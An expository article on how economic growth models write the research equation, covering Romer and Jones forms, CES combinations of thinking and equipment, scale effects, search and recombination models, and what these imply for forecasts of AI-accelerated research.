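# How growth models combine technology and intelligence in the production of scientific knowledge

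## The research equation and the quantities in it

Growth models are systems of equations that economists use to describe how a society's output changes over decades. In many of those written since 1990, lasting growth comes from new knowledge. The research equation in these models, or idea production function, describes how the rate of discovery depends on the researchers, their equipment and the knowledge they start from. Charles Jones wrote the standard version in 1995, for the productivity of a whole economy. Others have since fitted it to computer chips, farming, medicine and chess software. A growing group now applies it to AI research, to ask whether AI systems that help build better AI systems will make progress accelerate without limit.

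A growth model's forecast depends heavily on the functional form of its research equation, meaning the equation's shape before anyone puts numbers into it. For example, a field might grow from 100 researchers to 200 while its yearly discoveries rise from 10 to 14. A modeller who assumes that discoveries follow some power of the number of researchers will estimate that power at about 0.49 and forecast about 94 discoveries a year from 10,000 researchers. A second modeller, who assumes that discoveries level off as the field fills up, can fit the same two observations exactly and forecast only 23. Modellers can use data to estimate the numbers in a given form, but many forms fit about equally well over a narrow range, and forecasts of AI-driven growth lie far outside the range anyone has observed.

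### The equation term by term

The general form is

dA/dt = c · R^λ · A^(1−β)

The technology level A is the stock of usable knowledge, and dA/dt is the rate at which research adds to it. R is research effort, a single number that combines the thinking and equipment that go into research. The constant c converts units of effort into units of knowledge.

The crowding exponent λ determines how much discovery increases when more research effort is applied at a given time. At λ = 0.5, doubling the effort yields only 1.41 times as much discovery, because teams working at the same time duplicate one another's results. Economists call this duplication "stepping on toes", and most set λ between 0 and 1.

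Existing knowledge acts on discovery in two opposite ways. It supplies methods for the next discovery, and it also uses up the easy finds. The exponent 1 − β is the net effect. At β = 1 the two cancel, and a given effort adds the same amount of knowledge every year. Below 1, knowledge helps on balance; above 1, it hinders. (Paul Romer's model of 1990 has β at 0, while Jones's has it above 0.)

Both exponents are elasticities. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an elasticity as the percentage change in an output from a 1% change in one input, with the other inputs held constant. If the output is a fixed power of the input, the elasticity is that power.

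Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, which is how Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write the equation:

(dA/dt)/A = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

In this version, the level of technology affects its growth rate only through the difficulty exponent β. At β = 1, every doubling of technology halves the growth rate that a given research effort produces. For the growth rate to stay constant, effort has to grow fast enough to offset this, so λ times the growth rate of R must equal β times the growth rate of A. Technology then grows at λ/β times the growth rate of effort, and this ratio is the returns to research, r. With λ = 0.6 and β = 1.2, r is 0.5, and research effort that grows by 4% a year supports technology growth of 2% a year. A permanent 1% increase in the level of effort also eventually makes A about r% higher than it would have been.

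Different papers use A to measure different things. For a whole economy, A is usually total factor productivity, the output the economy gets from a given quantity of labour and capital. Cunningham and colleagues use algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard. Matching GPT-2, a language model from 2019, took 700 times less training compute in 2026 than in 2019, so A rose 700-fold by this measure.

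A has no natural unit, so estimates of β depend on how A is measured. If one researcher tracks A and another tracks A², the second will find half the β for the same events. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, therefore works with ratios of exponents, which can be identified from data, rather than with individual exponents. The problem is worse in chess. Elo scores are logarithms of an underlying strength, as Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, so chess programs whose Elo scores rise linearly are improving exponentially in strength. For such cases, Erdil and colleagues propose choosing the measure for which exponentially growing inputs should eventually produce exponential growth in A. This is sensible, but it means that the form of the equation partly determines how A is measured.

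### Slowing, exponential and hyperbolic growth

To see what β does by itself, hold research effort constant and choose units so that c · R^λ equals 1. What remains is dA/dt = A^(1−β). Gathering the A terms on one side and integrating from A = 1 at time 0 gives A^β = 1 + βt, and so

A = (1 + βt)^(1/β)

In the borderline case β = 0 the solution is the exponential, A = e^t. Three values of β give three different kinds of future:

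| β | Solution | A at t = 0.1 | A at t = 1 | A at t = 1.9 | A at t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 1.103 | 2.25 | 3.8 | 36 |
| 0 | e^t | 1.105 | 2.72 | 6.7 | about 22,000 |
| −0.5 | 1/(1 − t/2)² | 1.108 | 4 | 400 | none: infinite at t = 2 |

When β is above 0, technology rises forever, but its percentage growth rate falls. At β = 0.5, the growth rate falls to a sixth of its starting value by t = 10, even though the yearly additions get larger, and each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the one before. When β is exactly 0, growth is exponential and every doubling takes 0.69 units of time. When β is below 0, growth is hyperbolic. At β = −0.5, the first doubling takes 0.59 units, and each later one takes 0.71 times as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time, so the solution cannot continue past a certain date.

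Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The usual reading is that a hyperbola may describe a long stretch of growth and then fail as some limit takes effect, much as an exponential describes the early growth of a population that later runs out of room.

At t = 0.1 the three solutions differ by about 0.5%. Someone with a short record and ordinary measurement error could not tell them apart, even though one will soon reach a singularity and another is starting a long slowdown.

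Using the power A^(1−β) is itself a choice of functional form. With power functions, any growth faster than exponential is hyperbolic. Ord shows that this need not hold for other functions, using the general rule dA/dt = f(A). Climbing a small step dA takes a time of dA/f(A), and adding up these times gives the total time to go from the starting level to infinity. For f(A) = A^1.1 the total is finite, so technology reaches infinity at a finite date. For f(A) = A · log A it is infinite, so technology outgrows every exponential but remains finite at every date. Both functions have an elasticity of 1.1 at a technology level of about 22,000, so even a perfect measurement of the elasticity there would not distinguish them. Ord argues that the assumed functional form largely determines the result in the region between exponential growth and a singularity, which looks vanishingly thin when only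 powers of A are considered.

### Combining thinking with equipment

Research effort R depends on cognitive input L, which is the thinking that people or AI systems apply to research, and on research tools K, which are the instruments, laboratories and computers. A second function, R = F(L, K), combines the two, and modellers must choose its form separately.

The simplest common choice is the Cobb-Douglas function, which raises each input to a fixed power and multiplies the results: R = L^γ · K^(1−γ). *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses γ = 0.7, on the grounds that labour accounts for around 70% of spending on research and development. This spending share can serve as the exponent because, under Cobb-Douglas, a buyer who gets the most research for the money always spends the fraction γ on labour, whatever wages and equipment cost. With γ = 0.7, doubling labour while equipment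 stays the same raises research effort by a factor of 1.62.

Cobb-Douglas builds in one particular answer to the question of how well thinking can replace equipment. The CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution, leaves the answer open:

R = [a · L^ρ + (1 − a) · K^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight *a* gives the relative importance of thinking. The elasticity of substitution σ measures how readily one input replaces the other. If equipment becomes 1% cheaper relative to thinking, a cost-minimizing laboratory raises its ratio of equipment to thinking by σ%. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies this function to AI laboratories, with computing power for research as K.

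A CES function is a kind of average, and σ determines which kind. The last column of the table below shows the result of starting with one unit of each input, equally weighted, and multiplying the thinking by a thousand.

| σ | ρ | Type of average | Research effort after a thousandfold rise in L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | the smaller of the two | 1 |
| 0.5 | −1 | harmonic mean | just under 2 |
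| 1 | 0 | geometric mean (Cobb-Douglas) | 32 |
| 2 | 0.5 | between geometric and arithmetic | 266 |
| ∞ | 1 | arithmetic mean (perfect substitutes) | 500 |

If L had only doubled, the values in the rows from σ = 0.5 to the bottom of the table would have ranged from 1.33 to 1.5. The differences widen as one input outgrows the other, which abundant AI labour would cause. If the inputs are complements, the growing input can raise output only up to a ceiling.

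### What counts as technology and what counts as intelligence

Everyday language is a poor guide to where things belong in these equations, since "technology" and "intelligence" each cover several distinct quantities.

| Quantity | Everyday word | Usual place in the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Stock of knowledge | technology | A |
| Instruments and laboratories | technology | K |
| Computer hardware | technology | K if it runs experiments, L if it runs AI researchers |
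| AI software | technology | A in models of AI progress; elsewhere a multiplier on L or K |
| Number of researchers | intelligence | L, as a head count |
| Researchers' ability | intelligence | a multiplier on L |
| AI labour | intelligence | L, in human-researcher equivalents |

Hardware is the hardest quantity to represent, because the same chips can do several jobs. Cunningham and colleagues use separate symbols for the compute used to train models, to run experiments and to run finished models (inference compute). Tadepalli's model includes only inference compute, because it determines how many AI researchers can work at once. The model therefore cannot be used to test whether a shortage of chips for experiments would halt progress.

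Ability raises a different problem, because multiplying the number of researchers by an ability score implies that enough researchers can always make up for low ability. In Tadepalli's example, this means some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. It also implies that enough copies of a weak AI model could replace a strong one.

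AI labour also differs from AI intelligence. When A measures how cheaply an AI system of fixed ability runs, growth in A means more workers of the same ability. Ord calls runaway growth of this kind a "labour explosion" and treats it as a lower bound on what could happen, since AI systems could also research how to make themselves more intelligent.

### One AI system under different headings

Economists disagree about which row of that table AI belongs in. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, writes that AI could be seen as the latest general-purpose technology after electricity, semiconductors and the internet, or as the automation of intelligence itself, which may have broader effects than any of them. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, describes present-day AI as a tool that extends people who exercise judgment, which puts it closest to the K row.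 Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, groups AI with microscopes and particle accelerators as "machines", but he lets machines take over tasks that people used to do, so AI is not limited to a supporting role.

The choice can change the forecast even when everything else stays the same. Take a Cobb-Douglas function with γ = 0.7, set λ = 1 and β = 0.5, and hold people and machines constant at one unit each. Suppose advancing technology improves AI, which makes one of the two research inputs A times as productive.

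If the modeller treats AI as a research tool, K becomes K · A. Tools have an exponent of 0.3, so the total exponent on A rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Growth still slows, but A reaches 32 at t = 5, compared with about 12 if AI had no effect on research. If the modeller treats the same AI as cognitive input, L becomes L · A, the total exponent on A is 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2, and A reaches infinity at t = 5. If the modeller treats AI as an addition to the stock of knowledge, there is no new feedback loop. Technology jumps once and then continues along the old slowing path from a higher starting point.

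Cunningham and colleagues' general test is to add up the effects of a higher A on the rate of discovery through every route, with outside inputs held constant, and compare the total elasticity with 1. In the Cobb-Douglas example, growth therefore becomes hyperbolic when λ times the exponent on whichever input AI improves exceeds β.

Published models do this in different ways. Ord writes AI labour as compute multiplied by efficiency, L = C · A, with no human researchers and no separate tools, which changes the exponent on A from 1 − β to 1 + λ − β. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, replace researchers with capital. Because capital grows with output and output grows with technology, they arrive at the same exponent. But they also show that this change does not guarantee explosive growth. If λ/β is one third, a constant population still cannot sustain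 even exponential growth. With a growing population, automated research raises the long-run growth rate of technology from a third of the population's growth rate to a half. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several technologies that contribute to one another's research, rather than grouping them under a single heading.

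### Notation

Authors use different letters for the same quantities and, more dangerously, the same letters for different ones.

| Quantity | Symbol above | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty exponent | β | φ = 1 − β in Benjamin Jones, so φ = 1 means β = 0 |
| Returns to research | r = λ/β | Ord uses r for the whole exponent on A |
| Elasticity of substitution | σ | ε in Trammell and Korinek |
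| CES exponent | ρ = (σ − 1)/σ | θ in Benjamin Jones |
| Constant | c | δ in Tadepalli and Ord, θ in Erdil and colleagues |
| Research effort | R | I in Erdil and colleagues |
| Cognitive input | L | C in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*; C is compute in Ord and AI capability in Cunningham and colleagues |
| Research tools | K | K is inference compute in Cunningham and colleagues |

The letter θ needs the most care, because some papers use it for ρ and others for σ. A negative θ can only be ρ, since σ is never below zero. A value such as θ = 0.5 is ambiguous. If θ means σ, thinking and equipment are complements, but if it means ρ, then σ = 2 and they are substitutes.

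## Choosing how existing knowledge affects new discovery

The difficulty exponent β decides whether a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at a steady rate, or whether the research workforce has to expand every year. Write g for the growth rate of technology and g_R for the growth rate of research effort. The research equation is then g = c · R^λ · A^(−β), and differentiating it shows how the growth rate itself changes:

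(dg/dt)/g = λ · g_R − β · g

The first term is the push from growing effort. The second is the drag from rising difficulty.

In Paul Romer's model, λ is 1 and β is 0, so there is no drag. If the number of researchers is fixed, g stays at c · R forever. Doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate. Economists call such models fully endogenous because a policy such as a research subsidy can change the long-run growth rate.

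Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, made β positive. The drag then gets stronger as growth speeds up. Whenever g is above (λ/β) · g_R it falls, and whenever it is below that value it rises, so it settles at

g = (λ/β) · g_R = r · g_R

With a fixed number of researchers, g_R is zero and growth fades. The share of people who do research can't rise past 100%, so in the very long run human research effort grows only as fast as the population, and population growth determines how quickly technology improves. A research subsidy speeds up growth for a while and leaves technology at a higher level, but growth then returns to its old rate. Economists call this version semi-endogenous because growth comes from research, but its long-run rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given.

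If β is negative, the second term becomes another push, which gives the hyperbolic case.

### The scale effect

Romer's form gives implausible results when the number of researchers grows. With β = 0 and λ = 1, the growth rate of technology rises in proportion to research effort. If effort grows by 4% a year, a technology growth rate that starts at 2% passes 4% after 17 years and 100% in just under a century. Economists call this dependence of the growth rate on the size of the research workforce the scale effect.

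The scale effect arises because ideas are "nonrival", meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at once. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, explains that raising a million workers' productivity with computers takes a million computers, but someone has to write a spreadsheet program only once. More researchers therefore mean more ideas for everybody, and a larger population should be richer per person. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, points out that every model in this family has some kind of scale effect, including those whose titles say they have none. The models differ over whether a larger population raises the growth rate of income or only its level.

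Twentieth-century data are strong evidence against the view that adding researchers permanently raises the growth rate. Since the 1930s, the effective number of researchers contributing to US productivity has risen about twentyfold, while productivity growth has stayed flat or fallen. Romer's form with λ = 1 predicts that growth would have risen twentyfold too. Jones's form easily fits this record, because the increase in research effort can be offset by the increasing difficulty of discovery.

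Young (1998), in *Growth without Scale Effects*, stressed a drawback of that solution, which is that the model has no long-run growth unless something outside it keeps expanding. Both forms need some quantity that grows in strict proportion to itself, which is knowledge in Romer's and population in Jones's. Jones defends his choice on biological grounds, since cells and people reproduce in proportion to their numbers, whereas nothing comparable makes knowledge grow this way.

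### Why discovery might get harder, or easier

The usual argument for a positive β is that people make the easy discoveries first. Jones calls this "fishing out", comparing ideas to fish in a closed pond. Crawford gives examples from several fields in *It's far too early to call "peak ideas"*. Early chip makers worked with features 10 microns wide and could make progress by mechanizing manual steps. Chip makers now work in nanometres, where the random placement of single atoms spoils the pattern. Galileo learned a lot by rolling balls down slopes, while particle physicists now need the Large Hadron Collider.

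A second argument is that as knowledge accumulates, new researchers have to study longer before reaching the frontier and specialize more narrowly, which makes it harder to connect distant fields. Economists call this the burden of knowledge. Crawford pictures the frontier as the surface of an expanding sphere, with each researcher able to push out a patch of fixed size. Taken literally, this picture gives a value for β, though the value depends on how A is measured, as it did with chess ratings. The surface grows with the square of the radius, so if A is the radius, a fixed workforce advances it at a rate proportional to A^(−2), and β is 3. If A is the volume, the same workforce adds a constant amount each year, and β is 1.

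Fishing out depends on the subject matter and affects any researcher, human or AI, but the burden of knowledge arises partly because each human has to learn everything from scratch in one lifetime. A copied AI researcher starts with its training in place and, as Crawford notes, could have encyclopedic recall of the literature. If the burden accounts for much of the β that economists measure in human research, that figure is too high for AI. Crawford adds that AI could also overcome fishing out through scale, but in the equation that is a larger R with the same β.

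Discoveries also help with later discoveries. Calculus, microscopes and computers all made researchers more productive. A net benefit from existing knowledge only implies that β is below 1. β is below 0 only if doubling the stock of knowledge more than doubles what the same research effort finds in a year. At β = −0.5, doubling the stock would multiply yearly discoveries by about 2.8.

Growth has accelerated over many centuries, but this doesn't establish that β is negative. With β above 0, growth still accelerates as long as the growth of research effort speeds up enough. Crawford offers a better explanation than a negative β, which is that ideas have been getting harder to find since the Stone Age, but societies have more than compensated by putting ever more people, wealth and equipment into finding them. Jones notes that Michael Kremer's evidence on very long-run population growth fits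 both the Romer form and the semi-endogenous one.

### Spreading research over more products

Young proposed a way to keep β = 0 without the scale effect. The idea came from Seabury Gilfillan, a museum curator who wrote on invention in the 1930s and noticed how often inventors meet one need with many different devices. Gilfillan found twenty ways of doing the job of James Watt's "parallel motion", which guided a piston rod, and eighteen radically different methods of contraception. A larger market can support more variants, but each needs its own research to keep improving, so a growing research workforce may spread across more variants instead of improving each one faster.

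Jones reduces the argument to a few symbols. Let N be the population, s the share of it in research and B the number of products. Research per product is s · N/B, and each product improves at the rate

g = c · s · N/B

If B grows in proportion to N, population size no longer affects the growth rate. A larger country has more kinds of goods, which raises its standard of living, but each good improves no faster. Growth can continue with a constant population, and a policy that raises s raises growth permanently. The product-variety models thus keep these attractive features of Romer's form while removing the effect of population size on growth, which conflicts with the data.

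They manage this only if variety keeps exact pace with population. Suppose variety is B = N^κ, where N is population. If κ is below 1, research per product keeps rising and the scale effect returns. If κ is above 1, research per product falls toward zero, and only the growth in variety remains, which is proportional to population growth as in Jones's own form. Jones treats this dependence on κ = 1 as a serious weakness, and it is one in the infinitely long run, but it matters much less over a century. With population growing by 1% a year, a constant research share and κ = 0.9, growth of 2% a year would rise to only 2.2% in a hundred years.

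Data on single products are stronger evidence against the product-variety models, which predict that constant research effort on a product is enough to keep it improving at a constant rate. The number of transistors on a chip grew steadily at about 35% a year from the early 1970s, but sustaining that pace eventually took 18 times as much research effort as it had at the start.

Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026), in *Resetting the Innovation Clock*, accept this evidence and change the model to fit it. Firms improve an existing product until, at some random moment, they run out of ideas for it. The product then falls behind the average and leaves the market, and a new firm enters with a different product that has room for improvement. For example, engineers refined film cameras for decades, and then digital cameras gave them sensors and image processing to improve. Research on each product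 gets harder, but the economy as a whole can still grow at a constant rate. In the model fitted to data on US business establishments, a fall in population growth from 1% to zero lowers long-run growth in income per person only from 2% to 1.78%. In Jones's form, the same fall would eventually lower income growth per person to zero.

The result depends on the assumption that each new product enters at a fixed fraction of the current average quality, and so benefits from the progress made on everything else. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that without this assumption average quality would stall and the model would become semi-endogenous. The old disagreement about β therefore remains, but it is now about whether general progress lets people open each new field at a proportionally higher level or whether new fields get harder to find.

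*The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* makes a different objection.

The product-variety equation also implies that a country could speed up growth by cutting its number of products, because research per product would rise. The 2026 working paper calculates that, under standard assumptions, permanently shrinking variety to early modern levels would be worth as much as a one-time gain of about a hundredfold. Every country is unlikely to have overlooked such an opportunity. The conclusion does not follow if extra research on any one product quickly becomes almost useless, and Aghion and colleagues put a ceiling on how fast a product can improve. But returns that poor would nearly remove the scale effect by themselves, so growth in the number of products would no longer be the main explanation for its absence.

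Economists have not settled the matter. *The decades-long dispute over scale effects in the Theory of Economic Growth* (2019), a survey in the *Journal of Economic Surveys*, concludes that the evidence supports fully endogenous growth without scale effects, and that the remaining disagreement is over how to write the theory. The flat growth rate can't be used to choose between the two camps, since both built their models to reproduce it.

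The models have different implications for automated research. In Jones's form, a shortage of researchers holds back growth, and AI researchers relieve that shortage directly. In many of the rival models, the limit is commercial. Trammell and Korinek explain that an inventor profits from a better process only until somebody supersedes it. If innovations arrived ever faster, each monopoly would be shorter, and firms would stop paying for the research before growth could explode.

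### A tenfold rise in effort

The table shows how a permanent tenfold rise in research effort affects technology in the two basic forms, relative to its level without the rise. Both economies start at 1.3% growth and have λ = 1. In the Romer economy, β = 0 and effort is otherwise constant. In the Jones economy, β = 3.1, an estimate for the United States, and effort was already growing by 4% a year and continues to do so from its new level.

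| Years after the rise | Growth, β = 0 | Technology relative to old path, β = 0 | Growth, β = 3.1 | Technology relative to old path, β = 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.9% | 1 | 12.9% | 1 |
| 10 | 12.9% | 3.2 | 3.3% | 1.56 |
| 25 | 12.9% | 18 | 1.9% | 1.85 |
| 50 | 12.9% | 330 | 1.5% | 2.02 |
| Long run | 12.9% | no limit | 1.3% | 2.10 |

Growth jumps tenfold in both economies at first. In the Jones economy, most of the acceleration disappears within ten years because further advances become harder as technology improves. The final gain is a factor of 10^(1/3.1), or about 2.1, where the exponent comes from the returns to research.

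The lasting benefit of the sudden tenfold rise in effort equals 58 years of ordinary progress, because effort growing by 4% a year would have taken 58 years to rise tenfold. This holds for any positive β, since a higher β reduces the gain in technology and slows ordinary progress by the same proportion.

In a product-variety model, the effect of extra researchers on growth depends on where they come from. If the share of people in research rises tenfold, growth permanently rises tenfold, as in Romer's form. If the whole population rises tenfold, the number of products eventually rises with it, and the pace of improvement returns to what it was.

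In Jones's form, the transition to long-run growth can last longer than a working life, so the long-run formula may be a poor guide to growth in any particular half-century. Jones attributes only about 20% of US growth since 1950 to population growth. He attributes most of the rest to changes that can't continue indefinitely, such as longer schooling and a rising share of people in research.

### Ten million times more research effort

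*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* applies the Jones form to a much larger shock. It sets λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, so that 4% annual growth in the number of researchers produces 1.25% annual growth in productivity. It then asks how much research effort would have to rise for a century of progress to fit into a decade.

Technology has to grow ten times as fast, which in the long run requires effort to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%. Growth would take part of the decade to build up, so the calculation also includes an immediate jump in effort. A 21.5-fold jump multiplies technology's growth rate by ten at once, since 21.5^0.75 is 10. Ten years of 40% growth then multiply effort by another 29, for a total of about 620. If effort instead grows smoothly, it has to double roughly every year, according to the paper, or increase about a thousandfold over the decade.

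The paper's conservative scenario has AI research effort growing fivefold a year for ten years after AI matches human researchers, a total rise of about ten-million-fold. The paper calculates that this would raise productivity about 50-fold, equal to more than 300 years of progress at the present rate. Solving the equation in continuous time gives lower figures. Research effort would have to rise smoothly by about 2,700-fold to produce a century of progress, and a ten-million-fold rise would produce about 280 years. The paper's conclusion therefore still holds by a wide margin, provided the power law is correct.

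A power law with λ = 0.75 implies that the ten-millionth multiple of today's workforce is still fairly useful. A footnote in the paper, which credits the point to Philip Trammell, considers what happens if it is not. A growing population of AI researchers would take on the easily divided tasks first. The remaining tasks would be harder and harder to share out, until progress meant waiting for experiments that have to follow one another. To represent this, the footnote replaces the power of effort with a logarithm and, for simplicity, leaves out rising difficulty:

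g = θ · ln(R)

Here θ is a constant. The units of R are such that a 1% rise in effort raises growth by 0.75% today, exactly as in the power law. For small changes the two forms are nearly indistinguishable. For large ones they have little in common:

| Rise in research effort | Immediate rise in growth, power law | Immediate rise in growth, logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.6 times | 2.7 times |
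| 1,000 times | 178 times | 6.2 times |
| 10 million times | 178,000 times | 13 times |

Multiplying growth by ten takes a 21.5-fold rise in effort under the power law and about a 163,000-fold rise under the logarithm. Under the logarithm, ten million times the effort raises growth from 1.5% to 19.6%, above the 15% needed for a tenfold acceleration. According to the footnote, this is close enough to leave the case unclear, especially once rising difficulty is included again.

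The case looks weaker still over the whole decade, because effort reaches ten million times its starting level only at the end. If effort grows smoothly, the logarithmic form yields about 70 years of progress at today's rate. Restoring a β of 2.4 cuts this to about 35 years, which would still be dramatic for one decade but is far less than three centuries.

Young's model provides a basis for the logarithm. In it, the cost of improving a product rises exponentially with the size of the improvement, so the improvement a firm can buy rises only with the logarithm of its spending. Trammell and Korinek consider a more pessimistic possibility, in which growth approaches a fixed ceiling however many researchers there are. Automating research would then only bring the economy closer to that ceiling.

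Historical growth rates do little to rule out such cases, because steady growth depends on λ and β only through their ratio. If λ = 0.075 and β = 0.24, a tenth of the values in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a research workforce growing by 4% a year still produces 1.25% growth. But the ten-million-fold surge yields about 19 years of progress in the decade instead of 280. The paper cites some evidence that λ is above 0.5, and its forecast relies on that evidence holding for research workforces far larger than any in history.

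Trammell and Korinek add that the ceiling on the growth rate may itself rise as technology advances, because better hardware might let AI systems divide up research that human teams can't. Whether growth then becomes explosive depends on how quickly the ceiling rises with A, which they think anyone can only speculate about today.

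## Deriving the form from search and the combination of ideas

Past growth rates do little to show which form of the research equation is right, so some economists have tried to derive the form from a description of how researchers make discoveries. Their models start from the observations that people use only the best technique they know and that most new ideas combine old ones.

### Keeping the best of many draws

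*Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum 1997) treats research as a search through possible techniques. Each idea is a random draw from a fixed distribution of quality, and it matters only if it is better than the best technique found so far for making the same product.

The odds of success fall in the same way whatever the distribution. Any of the first n draws is equally likely to be the best, so the nth draw sets a record with probability 1/n. Ten draws produce 2.9 records on average, a hundred produce 5.2 and a thousand produce 7.5. *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994), which presents an earlier version of the model, counts each record as a patent. The yearly number of patents is then proportional to the year's research divided by the stock of all past research. If research grows by 4% a year, the stock eventually grows by 4% too, and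 the number of patents stays constant. This fitted the data, because US inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, although the number of researchers had risen steeply.

How much a record improves technology depends on how quickly techniques become rarer as quality rises in the distribution's upper tail. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) proves a general rule that, apart from random variation, the best of n draws has about the quality that one draw in n would exceed.

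| Tail | Chance that a draw beats x | Best of 10 | Best of 1,000 | Best of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, α = 3 | x^(−3) | 2.2 | 10 | 100 |
| Exponential | e^(−x) | 2.3 | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| Normal | roughly e^(−x²/2) | 1.3 | 3.1 | 4.8 |

Each thousandfold rise in draws multiplies the best technique by ten if the tail is Pareto, but adds only 6.9 to it if the tail is exponential.

Each tail implies its own research equation. For a Pareto tail with exponent α, the best technique is A = n^(1/α). If research effort R is the number of new draws a year, differentiating gives

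dA/dt = (1/α) · R · A^(1−α)

This is the standard research equation with λ = 1 and β = α. The difficulty exponent is simply the thinness of the tail, and the US estimate of 3.1 would mean that techniques twice as good are 8.6 times as rare. Other tails give other forms:

| Tail | Research equation | Constant effort | Exponentially growing effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-Pareto, 1/ln x | dA/dt = R · A | exponential growth | faster than exponential |
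| Pareto, x^(−α) | dA/dt = (1/α) · R · A^(1−α) | growth rate fades | exponential growth |
| Exponential, e^(−x) | dA/dt = R · e^(−A) | growth rate fades faster | a constant gain each year |

The log-Pareto row gives Romer's form. Jones considers this case unrealistic, partly because such a thick tail would make firms far more unequal in size than they are.

Kortum chose the Pareto tail because it is the only one for which the typical record is always the same percentage improvement. If the best technique has quality x, a record beats it by a factor of at least y with probability (xy)^(−α)/x^(−α) = y^(−α), which doesn't depend on x. With α = 3, one record in eight at least doubles the previous best, however good that was. A constant number of patents then produces steady growth. Kortum therefore inferred the Pareto tail from steady growth, and nobody has observed it directly in a list of techniques.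 Jones is uneasy about assuming a Pareto distribution because economists derive it in other fields, such as the study of city sizes and incomes.

The exponent is also uncertain. The econometric studies that Kortum cites mostly imply an α above 10, and with values in that range, industrial research explains only 10–20% of productivity growth.

Two simplifications also affect the derived equation. First, the distribution never changes, so past discoveries don't help with later ones. If they did, β would be lower than α. Second, each idea applies to a random product and has a random quality, so researchers can't direct their search. Intelligence could therefore help in this model only by increasing the number of draws per year.

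### Pairing old ideas

Weitzman (1998) argued in *Recombinant Growth* that new ideas come from combining old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties. A stock of A ideas contains A(A − 1)/2 pairs. The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* works through an example that starts with 100 ideas. Researchers try each pair once, and 1% of pairs turn out to be useful. The table continues the example for a few more rounds.

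| Round | Ideas at the start | New pairs to try | New useful ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 61 |
| 3 | 210 | 10,919 | 109 |
| 4 | 319 | 28,776 | 288 |
| 5 | 607 | 133,200 | 1,332 |
| 6 | 1,939 | 1,694,970 | 16,950 |

The number of ideas, A, grows faster than any exponential because each new idea can pair with every existing one. If 1% of pairs are useful, a new idea leads to roughly A/100 further ideas in the next round, and that number rises with A. But if only 0.5% of pairs are useful, the same process stops at about 186 ideas.

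Weitzman argued that the ultimate limit on growth is the capacity to turn potential ideas into usable ones. A simplified version shows why this restores a steady rate. Suppose that developing one idea costs m units of output and that society spends a share s of its output Y on doing so. Once there are more promising pairs than the budget can cover, extra pairs make no difference, and

dA/dt = s · Y/m

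If output is proportional to A, and we choose units so that Y = A, technology grows at the constant rate s/m. For example, spending 3% of output on ideas that cost 1.5 units each gives 2% growth.

The number of pairs no longer appears in the equation, which Jones finds disappointing in a theory about combinations. Steady growth now depends on assuming that the cost of developing an idea stays constant while the budget grows in proportion to technology. If the cost rises as technology advances, growth fades, and if it falls, growth becomes hyperbolic. If AI halved the cost once and for all, the growth rate would double permanently. *Endogenous Recombinant Growth* (Tsur and Zemel, 2006) extends the model by making the research budget a decision within it.

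Pairing can also produce exponential growth without a budget limit, if each idea is paired with a fixed number of others each year instead of all of them. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, use pairing to explain why the performance of most technologies improves exponentially, but at rates from 3% to 65% a year. They pair "operating ideas", which are ways of using a natural effect. The Wright brothers, for example, worked out how to control an aircraft by borrowing from bicycles, birds' wing tips and the vanes of windmills. The combinations run out unless science keeps supplying new basic ideas.

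In this model, fields improve at different rates because ideas are easier to build into some products than others. Circuits that carry information divide into modules that engineers can improve separately, but in machines that carry power, a change to one part often disrupts the others. Fields also differ in how performance changes with size. Doubling the size of a blast furnace, for instance, lowers its cost by about 40%. A field may therefore improve slowly even if its engineers have plenty of ideas.

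### Recipes with many ingredients

Jones combined the two approaches. Let N be the number of ingredients researchers have tried. A recipe can include or omit each ingredient, so N ingredients make 2^N possible recipes, counting the empty one. Each recipe's productivity is an independent draw, and people use the best recipe. If the distribution of productivity has an exponential tail, the best of n draws grows like ln n, so the productivity of the best recipe grows like ln(2^N) ≈ 0.69N.

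| Ingredients | Recipes | Typical best recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 6.9 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 13.9 |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 27.7 |

Doubling the number of ingredients squares the number of recipes but only doubles the quality of the best one. If the number of ingredients grows by 2% a year, so does productivity. The number of combinations grows just fast enough to offset the thin tail, so steady growth no longer requires a Pareto distribution.

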